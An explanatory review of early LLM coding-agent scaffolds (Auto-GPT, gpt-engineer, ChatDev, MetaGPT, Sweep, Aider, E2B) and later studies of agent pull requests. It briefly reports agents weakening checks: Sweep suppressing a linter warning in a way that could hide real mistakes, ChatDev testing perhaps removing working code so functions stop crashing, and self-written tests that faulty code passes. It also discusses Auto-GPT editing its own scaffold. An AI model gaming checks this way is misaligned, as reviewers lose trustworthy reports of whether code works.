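The most common explanation at the time was that agents forgot what they had done. Once the prompt was full, the scaffold left out older messages, so the model had no record of those steps unless the memory search brought them back. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window when agents strayed from their tasks. Omar, whose shoe-research agent had at one point got stuck on shoelaces, told Fast Company Middle East that agents could not recognize that they had already done something and were going in a loop.

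Forgetting probably explains some of the loops in long runs, but not the one in Corin's second investment agent, which got stuck within a few messages. Its first two replies contained identical plans and identical self-criticism. The plan began with analysing the current portfolio, but Corin had not supplied one and the agent had no command to request it. The "Do nothing" command produced no new information, so the next prompt was almost the same as the last, and a language model given almost the same prompt is likely to write almost the same reply. Yao and colleagues had already seen models repeat their own thoughts and actions in the much shorter runs of the ReAct experiments. A command to ask the user questions might have broken this loop, but a larger context window would not have.

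A second explanation was that the agent relied on feedback it had generated itself. The standing rules required the model to criticize itself constantly, but the criticism was just more text from the same model, added to the next prompt. Piltch's agent wrote that it would upload the files, then treated the upload as done. When the feedback came from outside, as with the misspelled "radius", the agent found and corrected the mistake. Zhou and colleagues saw the same contrast between checks in code and checks in words.

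Xiao offered a third explanation, that Auto-GPT had too few commands and that GPT-4 was not good enough at breaking a problem down into them. It is doubtful that Auto-GPT had too few commands, since a single command for running Python already covers most of what a computer can do. GPT-4's difficulty with breaking down problems fits the trials better. Corin's dinner-party agent had found usable recipes but abandoned them because they did not answer a question it had made up.

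All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody in these trials counted how many runs ended in a loop, and there were no controlled counts until the research group ARC Evals ran its tests.

### Could it improve itself?

The 1 April announcement moved quickly from discussing code that the agent writes to discussing the agent itself. Digital Trends put the maths demonstration under the heading "Improve its own code", but the code was a sample file, and correcting it did not change Auto-GPT.

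In principle, the agent could have edited a copy of its own scaffold, since Auto-GPT was a Python program in a public repository and one of its commands copied repositories. Someone would then have had to start the edited copy in place of the old one. The editing would also have been awkward, because the model had to write out the entire code in its reply to request an improved version. Once the prompt was full, a reply had room for 1,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred lines. Unlike Strnisa's tool, Auto-GPT had no command for changing a single line of a file.

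Auto-GPT could not alter GPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's servers. By default, the agent also did not keep its experience between runs. According to the README from Significant Gravitas, most versions of the memory store were wiped each time the program started. The next run began with the same model and instructions, regardless of what the last one had discovered.

### What became of it

Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023 and then built a commercial product, now spelled AutoGPT. The original agent is still available as AutoGPT Classic. AutoGPT's *Introduction* to it still describes the concept as letting a language model repeatedly decide what to do, and warns that the company no longer fixes the agent's security problems.

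The new product runs on the company's servers, and its paid plans had opened by June 2026. AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026) lists several features that would have helped users in 2023. The product's assistant shows a plan before it builds an agent, and the platform reports what each run costs. After a complicated job, the assistant saves the procedure for reuse, an ability close to the one Xiao had found missing.

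By October 2026 AutoGPT was selling 32 "Experts", including a bookkeeper, a recruiter and an email marketing manager. Only three (a product manager, a security engineer and a tester) were listed under software development. Each Expert has a job description rather than a standing instruction to increase the user's net worth, and much of their work is drafts for somebody to review.

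## Whole programs from one description: gpt-engineer, smol developer, ChatDev and MetaGPT

Auto-GPT left almost every step to the model, but in the spring and summer of 2023 other programmers built scaffolds that fixed the steps in advance. The user describes a program, the scaffold gives the model a set sequence of prompts, and the model produces a folder of code files. This is harder than writing a single script because the files have to fit together. If one file defines a function named save_score and another calls saveScore, the program crashes, and a model that writes each file in a separate reply can easily make that mistake.

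smol developer and gpt-engineer had one model write a plan before it wrote any code. ChatDev and MetaGPT divided the work among several prompted roles, so that the same model acted in turn as, say, the architect, the programmer and the tester of a software company.

### A plan, then the files

Shawn Wang, a programmer better known as swyx, released smol developer in May 2023, according to AgentWiki's *Smol Developer*. The original README, smol-ai's *smol developer*, describes a "junior developer" that builds a codebase from a product specification but "does not end the world or overpromise AGI". It had about 200 lines, half of them English, according to E2B's *Smol developer*. The consultancy deepsense.ai explained how it works in *Creating your whole codebase at once using LLMs* (2023):

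1. The user writes a description of the program and starts the tool.
2. The model writes a plan of the program's structure, listing its variables and functions.
3. The scaffold asks for the first piece of code, with the plan included in the prompt.
4. It adds the finished code to its memory and asks for the next piece, again with the plan, until the program is complete.

The plan keeps the names consistent. If it lists save_score, the model has that name in its context both when it writes the function and when it writes the code that calls it. But everything has to fit into the context window, and a mistake in the plan can spread to every file.

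The user then ran the program and pasted any error message back in as a new prompt, a step Wolverine automated. LogRocket reported that Wang used this method to make a browser plugin that summarizes articles, without writing any of its code. Reviewers at deepsense.ai found that getting a prompt right took several tries.

Anton Osika opened the gpt-engineer repository on 29 April 2023, and by 25 July it had about 39,400 stars, according to *Repository Overview*. The Decoder's *Text to Code Base* reported that it was at times the most followed project on GitHub. Before planning, the model asked about technical details such as the data format, and the user could answer or let the model decide. Piltch had wanted such questions from Auto-GPT, though some of gpt-engineer's were about things the user had already stated. The model then listed the main classes, functions and methods, wrote the code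 to match, and offered to install the necessary libraries and start the program. The scaffold also saved the messages from each step, so a user could edit them and run the step again, according to the README for *gpt-engineer*.

In October 2023 deepsense.ai asked several tools to write a program that learns to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. None produced a working program. Auto-GPT and BabyCoder, a version of BabyAGI for programming, stopped with errors, and BabyCoder sometimes lost track of the folders it had created. gpt-engineer and MetaGPT came closest. The test covered only one task, and training a classifier is harder than making the small games and web pages that most builders demonstrated.

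### A ChatDev run

ChatDev, by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, turns software development into a series of conversations between two agents at a time. One gives instructions and the other carries them out. Both are the same model with different standing instructions. For a request such as "develop a Gomoku game" (a board game in which five in a row wins), the run has five steps:

1. **Design.** Agents in roles such as chief executive and chief technology officer settle what the program should be like, including its users, its data and its interface.
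2. **Code writing.** A programmer agent writes the first version.
3. **Code completion.** The programmer fills in functions that the first version left as placeholders.
4. **Review.** A reviewer agent reads the code without running it and suggests changes, which the programmer makes.
5. **System testing.** The scaffold runs the program. A tester agent passes on any errors, and the programmer tries to fix them.

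A conversation ends when the two agents agree on a solution, when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the solution goes on to the next step, which saves room in the context window. The original version also had a documentation phase and produced a user manual, according to *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024).

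Qian and colleagues also prompted agents to ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing library, before responding to instructions. Without this prompting, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 84%. Unlike gpt-engineer, ChatDev put these questions to another copy of the model, which had no information about the user's wishes beyond the original request.

In the code review conversations, 35% of the discussion concerned methods the programmer had not implemented. In testing, the most common error, at 46%, was a missing module, a file or library that the program tried to load and could not find. Testing could repair these faults because they stop a program from running. But a Gomoku game that declared a winner at four stones in a row instead of five would still run, so system testing would not detect the mistake.

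### MetaGPT's documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) had the agents in *MetaGPT* exchange documents in fixed formats rather than chat. They objected that chat between agents resembles the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. The *MetaGPT* README (2023) dates the first code to 24 April 2023 and the public release to 30 June.

In MetaGPT, a product manager agent turns the request into a requirements document with goals, user stories and a comparison with existing products. An architect agent chooses the libraries, lists the files, defines the data structures and interfaces, and draws a diagram of the order in which parts of the program call each other. A project manager agent divides the work into one task per file, an engineer agent writes the files, and a quality assurance agent writes tests. The architect's definitions serve the same purpose as smol developer's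 plan but are much more detailed.

The scaffold keeps the documents in a shared pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs, so the architect reads the requirements but not the test reports. A role starts work once all the documents it needs have arrived.

Early versions of MetaGPT checked code only by having a model read it, and the model overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write and run unit tests. If a test fails, the agent compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code, then tries again, up to three times.

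In the demonstration in Hong and colleagues' appendix, every document follows the required format, but the documents describe the wrong program. The user asks for an app for drawing an image. The requirements document instead describes a colour meter, a tool that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The architect's design is also for a colour meter, and its "Anything UNCLEAR" section states that the requirement is clear. The tests could not run as printed, because the line that imports the class they test is only a comment. Hong and colleagues may have mixed up material from two runs.

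### Each paper's own system won

Qian and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,200 software descriptions covering education, work, life, games and creative tools. They compared ChatDev with gpt-engineer and MetaGPT, running all three on GPT-3.5.

| System | Programs that ran | Programs without placeholders | Time | Tokens | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-engineer | 35.8% | 50.2% | 16 s | 7,183 | 70 |
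| MetaGPT | 41.5% | 48.3% | 154 s | 29,279 | 153 |
| ChatDev | 88.0% | 56.0% | 148 s | 22,949 | 144 |

A ChatDev program cost about three and a half cents at GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 price for prompt tokens, or slightly more because replies cost more than prompts. The testing step raised the share of programs that ran from 81% to 88%, but the share containing placeholder code also rose, from 42.5% to 44%. Some functions may have stopped crashing because their working code was removed, though Qian and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

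Removing the role descriptions from the prompts hurt most, reducing the share of programs that ran to 58%. One reason the researchers give is that the reviewer's comments became vague. Another is that the programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the model wrote only command-line programs. So the role description also contained a product requirement that a user could have put in the request.

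Hong and colleagues compared systems on seven tasks from their own collection of 70, including the games Snake and 2048 and a program for processing Excel data. People rated each program's "executability" as 1 (did not work), 2 (ran but was imperfect), 3 (nearly perfect) or 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.9 and ChatDev 2.1, though a second table gives 3.75 and 2.25. Auto-GPT and a LangChain agent with a Python session scored 1 on all seven tasks. For Auto-GPT, this is a much clearer result than the reviewers' anecdotes. On average, a MetaGPT program took about nine minutes and 31,000 tokens and needed 0.83 corrections by hand, each of up to three lines, compared with 2.5 for a ChatDev program.

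MetaGPT therefore beats ChatDev easily in one paper but loses to it easily in the other. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. In a separate test on five tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 but 2.8 with GPT-3.5, the model that Qian and colleagues used. The papers also use different tasks and measures, in each case chosen by the builders of one of the systems, so I would not rank the two on this evidence.

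Hong and colleagues also tested which roles mattered, but on only two tasks. With only the engineer, the programs scored 1.0, needed ten corrections and cost $0.92 each. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, but increased the cost to $1.39.

### What the HumanEval score shows

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP on the first submission. Hong and colleagues compare the HumanEval score with the 67% that OpenAI published for GPT-4 alone. By that comparison, the simulated company appears to add about 19 points.

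MetaGPT's appendix gives a tougher comparison. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, working alone, averaged 72.4% over five runs, or 81.2% when the code was extracted from each reply before scoring. The paper also reports that running the code accounts for 4.2 points of MetaGPT's 85.9%, which leaves 81.7% without it. If MetaGPT used a similar version of GPT-4, the roles and documents together added about half a point, and running the code accounted for most of the gain. Reflexion, in which a single model ran tests it had written itself, had reached 91.0%.

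HumanEval is not quite a fair test of MetaGPT, because each problem requires only one function, which leaves the architect role hardly anything to design. For the same reason, a high HumanEval score is poor evidence that the roles help with whole programs.

### Did the program meet the request?

None of these measures settles that question. Qian and colleagues scored consistency with the request by comparing an embedding of the description with an embedding of the code. All three systems scored between 0.76 and 0.80, although one of them produced more than twice as many running programs as the others. This is unsurprising, because the code for a Snake game can match the topic of the description even if the game doesn't work. The human raters in the MetaGPT comparison could take the request into account, but they gave one overall grade instead of checking a list of requirements.

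In December 2023 two students at the University of Toronto, Guo and Yeung, in *Dev GPTeam*, did write such lists. They chose ten small games and set out 8 to 12 requirements for each, such as a brick disappearing when the ball hits it. They generated each game three times with each method and counted the requirements that the best version met:

- ChatGPT with a one-line request met 38 of 96, or 40%.
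- ChatGPT with a prompt describing a role and a workflow met 48, or 50%.
- Dev GPTeam, which used GPT-4 as product manager, developer and tester, met 73, or 76%.

The product manager agent in Dev GPTeam questioned the user before coding began, so part of the improvement came from the extra information the user supplied. Writing down the requirements was also easier than meeting them. For Tetris, the product manager recorded 8 of the 10 requirements, and the finished game met 3. Guo and Yeung graded their own system, but their method at least shows which parts of a game were missing.

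They ran into placeholders too. GPT-4 kept writing functions that contained only a comment and Python's "pass" statement, which does nothing. Changing the model's settings made no difference, but asking for complete code three times in a row, in capital letters, worked.

The largest study of such failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), gave ChatDev 32 programs to write and judged 25.0% of them correct. The same system scored 89.6% on HumanEval. The paper's failure counts suggest that MetaGPT did only slightly better than ChatDev, with perhaps 12 correct programs out of 30 against ChatDev's 10.

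Two of the failures would not stop a program from running. Asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", ChatDev wrote one that takes pairs of board coordinates. Asked for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, it used a short fixed list, even when the researchers ruled this out in the prompt.

Cemri and colleagues began by reading 150 traces, which are full records of runs, and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

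- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores part of the task, repeats a finished step or does not recognize when to stop.
- **Coordination between agents:** one agent withholds information, ignores what another has written or fails to ask about something unclear.
- **Checking:** the run ends too early, or the check is missing, incomplete or wrong.

Cemri and colleagues then applied the list to 1,642 traces from seven systems, using a language model to do most of the labelling. The first version of their study covered five systems.

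They also tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role instructions, including a rule that only the senior agent could end a conversation, raised the number of correct programs from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). Turning the fixed sequence into a loop, which ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, raised it to 13 (40.6%). The team's design clearly made some difference, but it is hard to be sure how much with so few programs, and most of them were still wrong.

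Later researchers have questioned both the list of failure types and the use of agent teams. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures reported on GitHub by people building and maintaining agent systems, and 63% of them didn't match any of the 14 types. The list covers coordination between agents better than the everyday problems of keeping such a system working. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a single agent with the same tools and information often matches or outperforms several agents, at much lower cost.

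### A to-do list, a task tracker and a counter

*tddGPT*, a small 2023 project, followed test-driven development, a method human programmers had long used. The agent wrote a project plan, turned the requirements into tests, then wrote code and debugged it until all the tests passed. It had three tools, for running commands, reading files and writing files.

Passing tests gives the agent a better reason to stop than the absence of a crash. A test for the chess program could have tried the move "Qd4" and failed. But the model wrote the tests, so faulty code could pass them, as with Reflexion on MBPP.

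The README lists three finished apps: a to-do list built with GPT-4 Turbo, a task tracker built with GPT-4, and a counter built with a specially trained GPT-3.5. It describes the project as early alpha. Programmers often write apps like these as exercises, so the models had probably seen many examples in training. The list fairly represents what such an agent could build without help at the end of 2023. Qian and colleagues similarly wrote that ChatDev suited prototypes better than complex applications. They noted that it tended to implement simple logic and that, when asked for an information system, it could use fixed sample data instead of a database.

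### From gpt-engineer to Lovable

Osika later co-founded Lovable, a Swedish company that first offered its app builder as GPT Engineer and renamed it Lovable in late 2024. The open-source project stayed separate. According to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-engineer* page, a board of long-term contributors governs the project, and its mission is to maintain tools for people who build coding agents.

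In a mid-2025 update, deepsense.ai listed Lovable among the tools that build an app through a chat in the browser and put it online with one click. Lovable could also set up a database and scan the app for security problems. Its users can look at a working version and ask for changes, whereas gpt-engineer asked its questions before writing any code, when users often do not yet know what they want.

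## From a reported issue to a pull request: Sweep and Aider

gpt-engineer and ChatDev started with an empty folder, but most programming work consists of changing software that already exists. Sweep and Aider, both from 2023, gave GPT-4 that kind of job. Both relied on Git, the program that records a repository's commits. The agent needed Git to get the code and hand in its changes, and the people around it needed Git to inspect those changes and reject or undo them.

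William Zeng and Kevin Lu founded the startup Sweep and called their agent an "AI junior developer". Users installed it as an app on GitHub and assigned it work by opening an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or request, with a title that began with "Sweep:". Sweep then opened a pull request. Zeng explained on Product Hunt's *Sweep* page that the app had permission to write pull requests but not to merge them. Sweep's users reviewed a finished set of changes instead of having to approve each command before they could tell where it would lead, as Auto-GPT's users did.

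### One issue, step by step

*Sweep's Core Algorithm* (Lu, 2023) follows an issue about Sweep's own code, which stored temporary files in a folder called /tmp. Windows has no such folder, so the issue was a request for a method that works on any operating system.

1. **Clone.** Sweep makes its own copy of the repository.
2. **Search.** A repository can have thousands of files, far too many for the context window. Sweep has already cut them into snippets, and it picks the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the issue. It ranks these by how often and how recently people have committed changes to them, on the assumption that busy files will change again, and keeps four. It also adds any file the issue mentions and an outline of the surrounding code.
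3. **Plan.** GPT-4 names the cause, describes a fix and lists the files to modify or create, with instructions for each.
4. **Edit.** GPT-4 writes the changes to each file, and the scaffold applies them.
5. **Commit and open the request.** Sweep commits the edits to a branch, a separate line of commits that leaves the main version alone, and opens a pull request.
6. **Self-review.** GPT-4 reads the changes and, if something is clearly broken, comments on its own pull request. Sweep then revises the code, for at most three rounds.
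7. **Checks.** GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for continuous integration, runs the project's tests. Sweep treats a failure like a comment from a user.
8. **Review.** The user reads the result. A general comment restarts the whole process, while a comment on a particular piece of code makes Sweep edit only that file.

The scaffold also corrects the plan by changing "modify" to "create" when GPT-4 lists a nonexistent file to modify. Lu had noticed GPT-4 writing NavBar.tsx when the file was called Navbar.tsx. The correction would then create a useless second file, and Lu hoped to have the scaffold search for similar names instead.

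Every later step depends on the search finding the right code. The package page for Sweep advised users to name the file or function to look at, say what to change and add any background a person would need. For a simple problem, one line and a file name would do. A user who knew which file to name and what to change had already done much of the diagnosis.

### What the failed checks added

The first version of Sweep did not read the checks. Its pull requests often contained undefined variables or syntax errors, so Zeng and Lu had to test any change of more than ten lines on their own computers. In *Letting an AI run GitHub Actions*, Lu (2023) described this as "defeating the purpose of Sweep".

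The obstacle was the length of the logs. One failed check on Sweep's website produced 11,000 tokens, mostly about setting up the test machine. Removing the timestamps cut this to about 6,000 tokens, and removing the download progress lines cut it to 2,866. GPT-3.5 then copied the lines with the error, and the scaffold posted them on the pull request for GPT-4 to deal with.

Lu also tried having GPT-3.5 suggest a fix. It had not seen the changes, so its advice was often wrong, and GPT-4 tended to follow it anyway. In one test, pylint, a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code, flagged a line in a neural network that was correct. GPT-3.5 would have suggested an addition that broke the script. Given only the error message, Sweep made pylint ignore the line. That was right in this case, but it would have hidden a real mistake.

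By October Sweep had its own sandbox, because GitHub Actions could take minutes to run a simple check. Lu (2023), in *AI-powered junior dev meets Trunk, a super-linter*, published on the company's website, describes how Sweep checked code there. It ran a formatter, which tidies the layout of the code, then a linter such as pylint, then a type-checker, which catches errors such as text where the program expects a number. After every repair it went back to the formatter, because GPT-4's repairs sometimes broke the syntax again. Lu set a limit of 15 rounds and found that many files passed all the checks around the tenth.

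### GPT-4 writes tests for ClonedRepo

Sweep copies repositories using a class (a bundle of related functions) called ClonedRepo, which had no tests. The founders opened an issue asking Sweep to write some, and *Having GPT-4 Iterate on Unit Tests like a Human* (Zeng, 2023) describes the result.

Sweep found the right file, which was about 370 lines long, and extracted the 250 or so relevant lines. One function there, get_file_contents, opens a file in the copied repository and returns its text. GPT-4 wrote a test that replaced Python's "open" function with a mock, a stand-in that always returns the words "file content", and checked that get_file_contents returned those words.

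The test crashed because Python's tool for inserting mocks needs the module name as well as the function name, and the test gave only "open". Sweep read the error message, changed the name to "builtins.open", committed the correction and ran the tests again. Zeng reported that they now worked.

This is the Wolverine loop inside a pull request, with the repair preserved as a separate commit that a reviewer can read. The test itself is weak, however. It also replaces the function that builds the file's path, so it would pass even if ClonedRepo looked in the wrong folder. As printed in Zeng's post, it would fail on most computers, because get_file_contents first checks that the file exists and the test does not replace that check. (The complete test file may have handled this elsewhere.)

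Zeng argued that the same loop could find and fix bugs in the original code. In this case, the only mistake it found was in the test, and Reflexion's results on MBPP had already shown that GPT-4's own tests could be unreliable.

### The limits Sweep published

The mid-2023 README for Sweep ruled out changes to more than three files or 150 lines, such as moving a whole project from one machine-learning library to another. Sweep could not edit images or obtain access keys for outside services. Unless the user supplied the documentation, it also did badly with programming interfaces that had changed since 2022, because most of GPT-4's training data predated those changes. Sweep later began to search some documentation itself, and a newer README raised the limit to ten files or 400 lines.

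According to Sweep's documentation, the agent could fix bugs only when the user had a good idea of the cause, because it did not yet have a terminal or debugging tools. It was good at tasks "where the changes are obvious", such as adding a menu item.

Sweep's founders told Tizkova (2023), in *Sweep Founders Share Learnings from Building an AI Coding Assistant*, that Sweep handled about 100 pull requests a day, but they did not say how many were merged. They blamed prompts for roughly 20% of failures and "all kinds of other issues" for the rest. Sweep ran its steps in a fixed order, so the founders could usually find the step that had gone wrong. They found restarting a failed job more practical than interrupting it. They also limited free users to five GPT-4 jobs a month so people would bring real work instead of experiments.

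AutoPR, which began as a weekend project in March 2023, worked in much the same way. When a user added a label to an issue, it planned a fix, wrote the code, pushed a branch and opened a pull request. Its developer later recalled that, like most demos of the period, it "worked about 20% of the time". This figure is an estimate from memory, but Sweep's founders published no success rate.

### Why editing a file was hard

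GPT-4 could write a complex program from scratch but struggled to add log messages to a 200-line file without stopping halfway. *Why getting GPT-4 to modify files is hard* (Lu, 2023) describes the methods Sweep tried.

The simplest way to edit a file was to have GPT-4 write out the whole file again. In files of more than about 50 lines, it would eventually put a comment such as "# Rest of the code" in place of the code. A person using ChatGPT knows to keep the old lines, but a program that saves the reply deletes them. Sweep tried to restore the missing lines but could not always tell which ones they were, and in its first few weeks it sometimes deleted enormous sections of code.

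Next, GPT-4 had to give the numbers of the lines to replace. Sweep printed a number beside every line, but GPT-4 still copied the wrong ones. An error of one line could delete a function's return statement or duplicate a line.

Sweep then borrowed search-and-replace blocks from Aider. The model quotes the lines to change and writes the new version underneath, and the scaffold searches the file for the quoted lines. This worked much better, probably because copying code is easier for a language model than counting lines. But GPT-4 also misquoted code. When asked to add a log message to a function called create_task, it might write start_task in both halves of the block. A scaffold that requires an exact match will reject this edit, and one that accepts a near match will rename the function and break any code that calls it.

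Sweep responded by splitting the job into two steps. First, GPT-4 quoted the passage to be changed, and the scaffold found the closest match in the file, discarding anything less than 50% similar. GPT-4 then received the matching passage from the file and rewrote it. Lu wrote that this guaranteed there would be no unintended edits. That claim is too strong, because GPT-4 still had to copy the passage correctly while changing it.

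Splitting a long function into shorter ones requires moving code without altering it, and GPT-4 tended to leave an extra copy of a line behind. The founders therefore stopped using the model to copy code for this kind of edit. In Zeng (2023), *Large Language Models are Bad at Refactoring Code*, GPT-4 only chooses which lines to move and names the new function. Rope, an ordinary program that analyses the structure of Python code, then moves the lines.

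### Aider's benchmarks

Paul Gauthier's Aider is a command-line tool for chatting with a model about code in a repository on the programmer's own computer. Gauthier measured the formats against each other, which Sweep's founders had not done in public.

The first test, Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, appeared in mid-2023 and used 133 Python exercises from the practice site Exercism. The model got written instructions and an unfinished file. If its code failed the exercise's tests, it saw the errors and had one more attempt. To pass, it had to write correct code and present it in a form that Aider could save.

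At the end of the year, Gauthier added a harder test in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. In each of the test's 89 tasks, the model has to move a function out of a class in a large file. This time Gauthier compared search-and-replace blocks with unified diffs, the format Git normally uses to display changes. A unified diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and includes a few unchanged lines to show where the change belongs.

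| Test and model | Whole file | Search-and-replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises, GPT-3.5 (February version) | 46% | 30% | – |
| Exercises, GPT-3.5 (June versions) | 39% | about 19% | – |
| Moving functions, GPT-4 (June version) | – | 26% | 59% |
| Moving functions, GPT-4 Turbo | – | 20% | 61% |

The exercise scores for whole files are from the first attempt. GPT-3.5 did far better when it could return whole files. GPT-4 did about equally well with whole files and blocks, and Gauthier chose blocks for it because they were faster and cheaper. Lu estimated that 600 lines of code take about 15,000 tokens. At the price of the larger GPT-4 model, rewriting all 600 lines to change one would cost $1.80.

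Function calling did worse than plain whole-file replies with every model, although OpenAI had introduced it to make replies more dependable. GPT-3.5 often invented a function called "python" and put an entire file into it. Code sent as JSON also needs escaping. Strnisa's CreateFile command had avoided the same problem in the shell.

Unified diffs brought a large gain, only part of which came from making GPT-4 Turbo less "lazy", the word in the title of Gauthier's post for writing comments in place of code. The model wrote such comments in 12 of the 89 tasks with blocks and in 4 with unified diffs. It completed about 36 more tasks with unified diffs, so most of the improvement must have had other causes. One is that GPT-4 had seen many unified diffs in training. Gauthier also asked for whole functions instead of scattered single lines; without that instruction, editing errors rose by 30–50%.

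A normal unified diff includes line numbers, which GPT-4 got wrong here too. Gauthier told it to leave them out and had Aider find the old lines and replace them, so this was still search and replace in a more familiar notation. GPT-4 also omitted comments, plus signs and indentation. Aider therefore tried several ways of fitting a faulty diff to the file, and when Gauthier switched this off on the Exercism test, editing errors increased ninefold. An agent that rejected faulty diffs would have seemed a much worse programmer with the same model.

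The harder test has its own weakness, which Gauthier acknowledged. It checks that the file is valid Python and that the moved function is about the right size, but it does not run the function. It also includes files too large for the June GPT-4's context window, so that model could not have scored more than 72%. (Gauthier tried telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. Scores went down.)

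### Commits that can be undone

Aider changes the files on the programmer's computer immediately, so the programmer reviews edits after they are made. To make this safe, Aider automatically commits each change with a message describing it. According to Aider's *Git integration*, /diff shows what has changed since the user's last message, and /undo discards the last change.

Programmers often have unfinished work in the files they ask Aider to edit. According to Aider's documentation, the tool commits that work separately before it edits anything, so undoing the model's change does not destroy the programmer's work. Users can turn the commits off, though the documentation advises against it.

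Undoing a commit restores only the files in the repository. If someone has already run the new code and it has deleted customer records, the records stay deleted.

### Agent pull requests at scale

Tools that turn issues into pull requests became a standard product. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a project's maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which then opens a pull request. Sweep instead became an assistant inside JetBrains code editors. Its makers describe it as "much faster but less agentic" than a competitor.

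*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests made by five agents on GitHub up to June 2025. By February 2026 the dataset covered 932,791 pull requests (*AIDev*, 2026). Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests from popular projects with 6,628 human ones from the same projects.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 merged or closed agent pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025.

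| Author | Merged (Li and colleagues) | Merged, leaving out undecided requests | Merged (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 83% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 62% | 76% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 71% | 54% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54% | 69% |

In the first study, people did better than every agent. But the accepted and rejected shares do not add up to 100%, presumably because some requests were still open when Li and colleagues collected the data. For Copilot, the missing share is about 30%. The middle column leaves these requests out, which puts Copilot above Devin.

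The ranking changes again in the later study, so these figures are a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. Two other studies from February 2026 differ even on Copilot alone. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives it an average of 45%, and *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives 68%. The figures also depend on how developers use each agent. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. That developer may have thrown away the bad attempts before anyone else saw them.

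A fairer comparison holds the people and projects constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. It also cites Ehsani and colleagues, who found that agents' pull requests failed mainly because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. Larger changes did worse, much as Sweep's makers had warned. Documentation changes did best. Li and colleagues found that projects merged 88.6% of Codex's, against 76.5% of those by people.

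A merge does not show that anyone read the code carefully. In Li and colleagues' sample, 58% of agent pull requests had no recorded review, as did 75% of human ones. Half of Codex's accepted requests went through within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent requests with as many human ones to look for damage this might have done. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

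## Handing over deployment: E2B and DevOpsGPT

After a pull request is merged, someone still has to deploy the new version to a server before users see the change. Two open-source projects from 2023, E2B and DevOpsGPT, were meant to let agents handle deployment too.

### What deployment asks of an agent

Suppose an agent has written a small web shop that passes all its tests on a programmer's laptop. To put the shop online, it has to:

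- log in to a server or cloud account, using credentials such as a password or an access key
- configure the server to accept web traffic and restart the program after a crash
- install the dependencies, the outside packages the program needs, in versions that work together
- give the program its secrets, such as the database password, without leaving them in code that others can read
- check that the shop works for a customer, and not just that the program has started
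- keep a way back to the previous version.

Ordinary tests reveal little about most of these steps, because they run in an environment that somebody has already set up. The check on the finished service also has to be quite exact. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an inventory service must report that it is ready only while it can reach its database, so a program that starts without errors but always answers "ready" would fail.

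Some mistakes are easy to reverse, but reversing others takes preparation. As *CoAgent* (2026) explains, nothing can reconstruct a database after DROP DATABASE has deleted it, so a scaffold that offers an undo must save a copy before running the command.

| Action | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Installing packages or changing server settings | Usually, by rebuilding the server from saved files |
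| Releasing a faulty version | Yes, if the old version still exists and works with the current data |
| Exposing a password or access key | Only in part: the owner can cancel it, but not what others did with it |
| Deleting or overwriting data | Only from a copy made beforehand |
| Sending an email or making a payment | No, though an apology or a refund may help |

### E2B's agent and the Stripe checkout

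Vasek Mlejnsky and Tomas Valenta ran DevBook, a startup in Prague that let programmers try out code inside online documentation. In March 2023, burned out and seeing no growth, they took a break to experiment with OpenAI's models. They wanted an agent to connect the services that every new project needed, such as payments, analytics and email. The agent they built, which Mlejnsky described in Latent Space's *Why Every Agent needs Open Source Cloud Sandboxes*, copied a GitHub repository, wrote code, started the server and tested it. As Mlejnsky remembers it, they then had the agent deploy the result to Railway, a hosting service. A post about the demo drew about half a million views within days.

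The founders published the code as E2B, short for "English to bits". An early README described a product in which a developer wrote a short specification in plain English and an agent implemented it. The agent had tools for writing files, running code and commands, installing dependencies and deploying. It worked in an isolated cloud environment built on Firecracker, software that runs small virtual machines.

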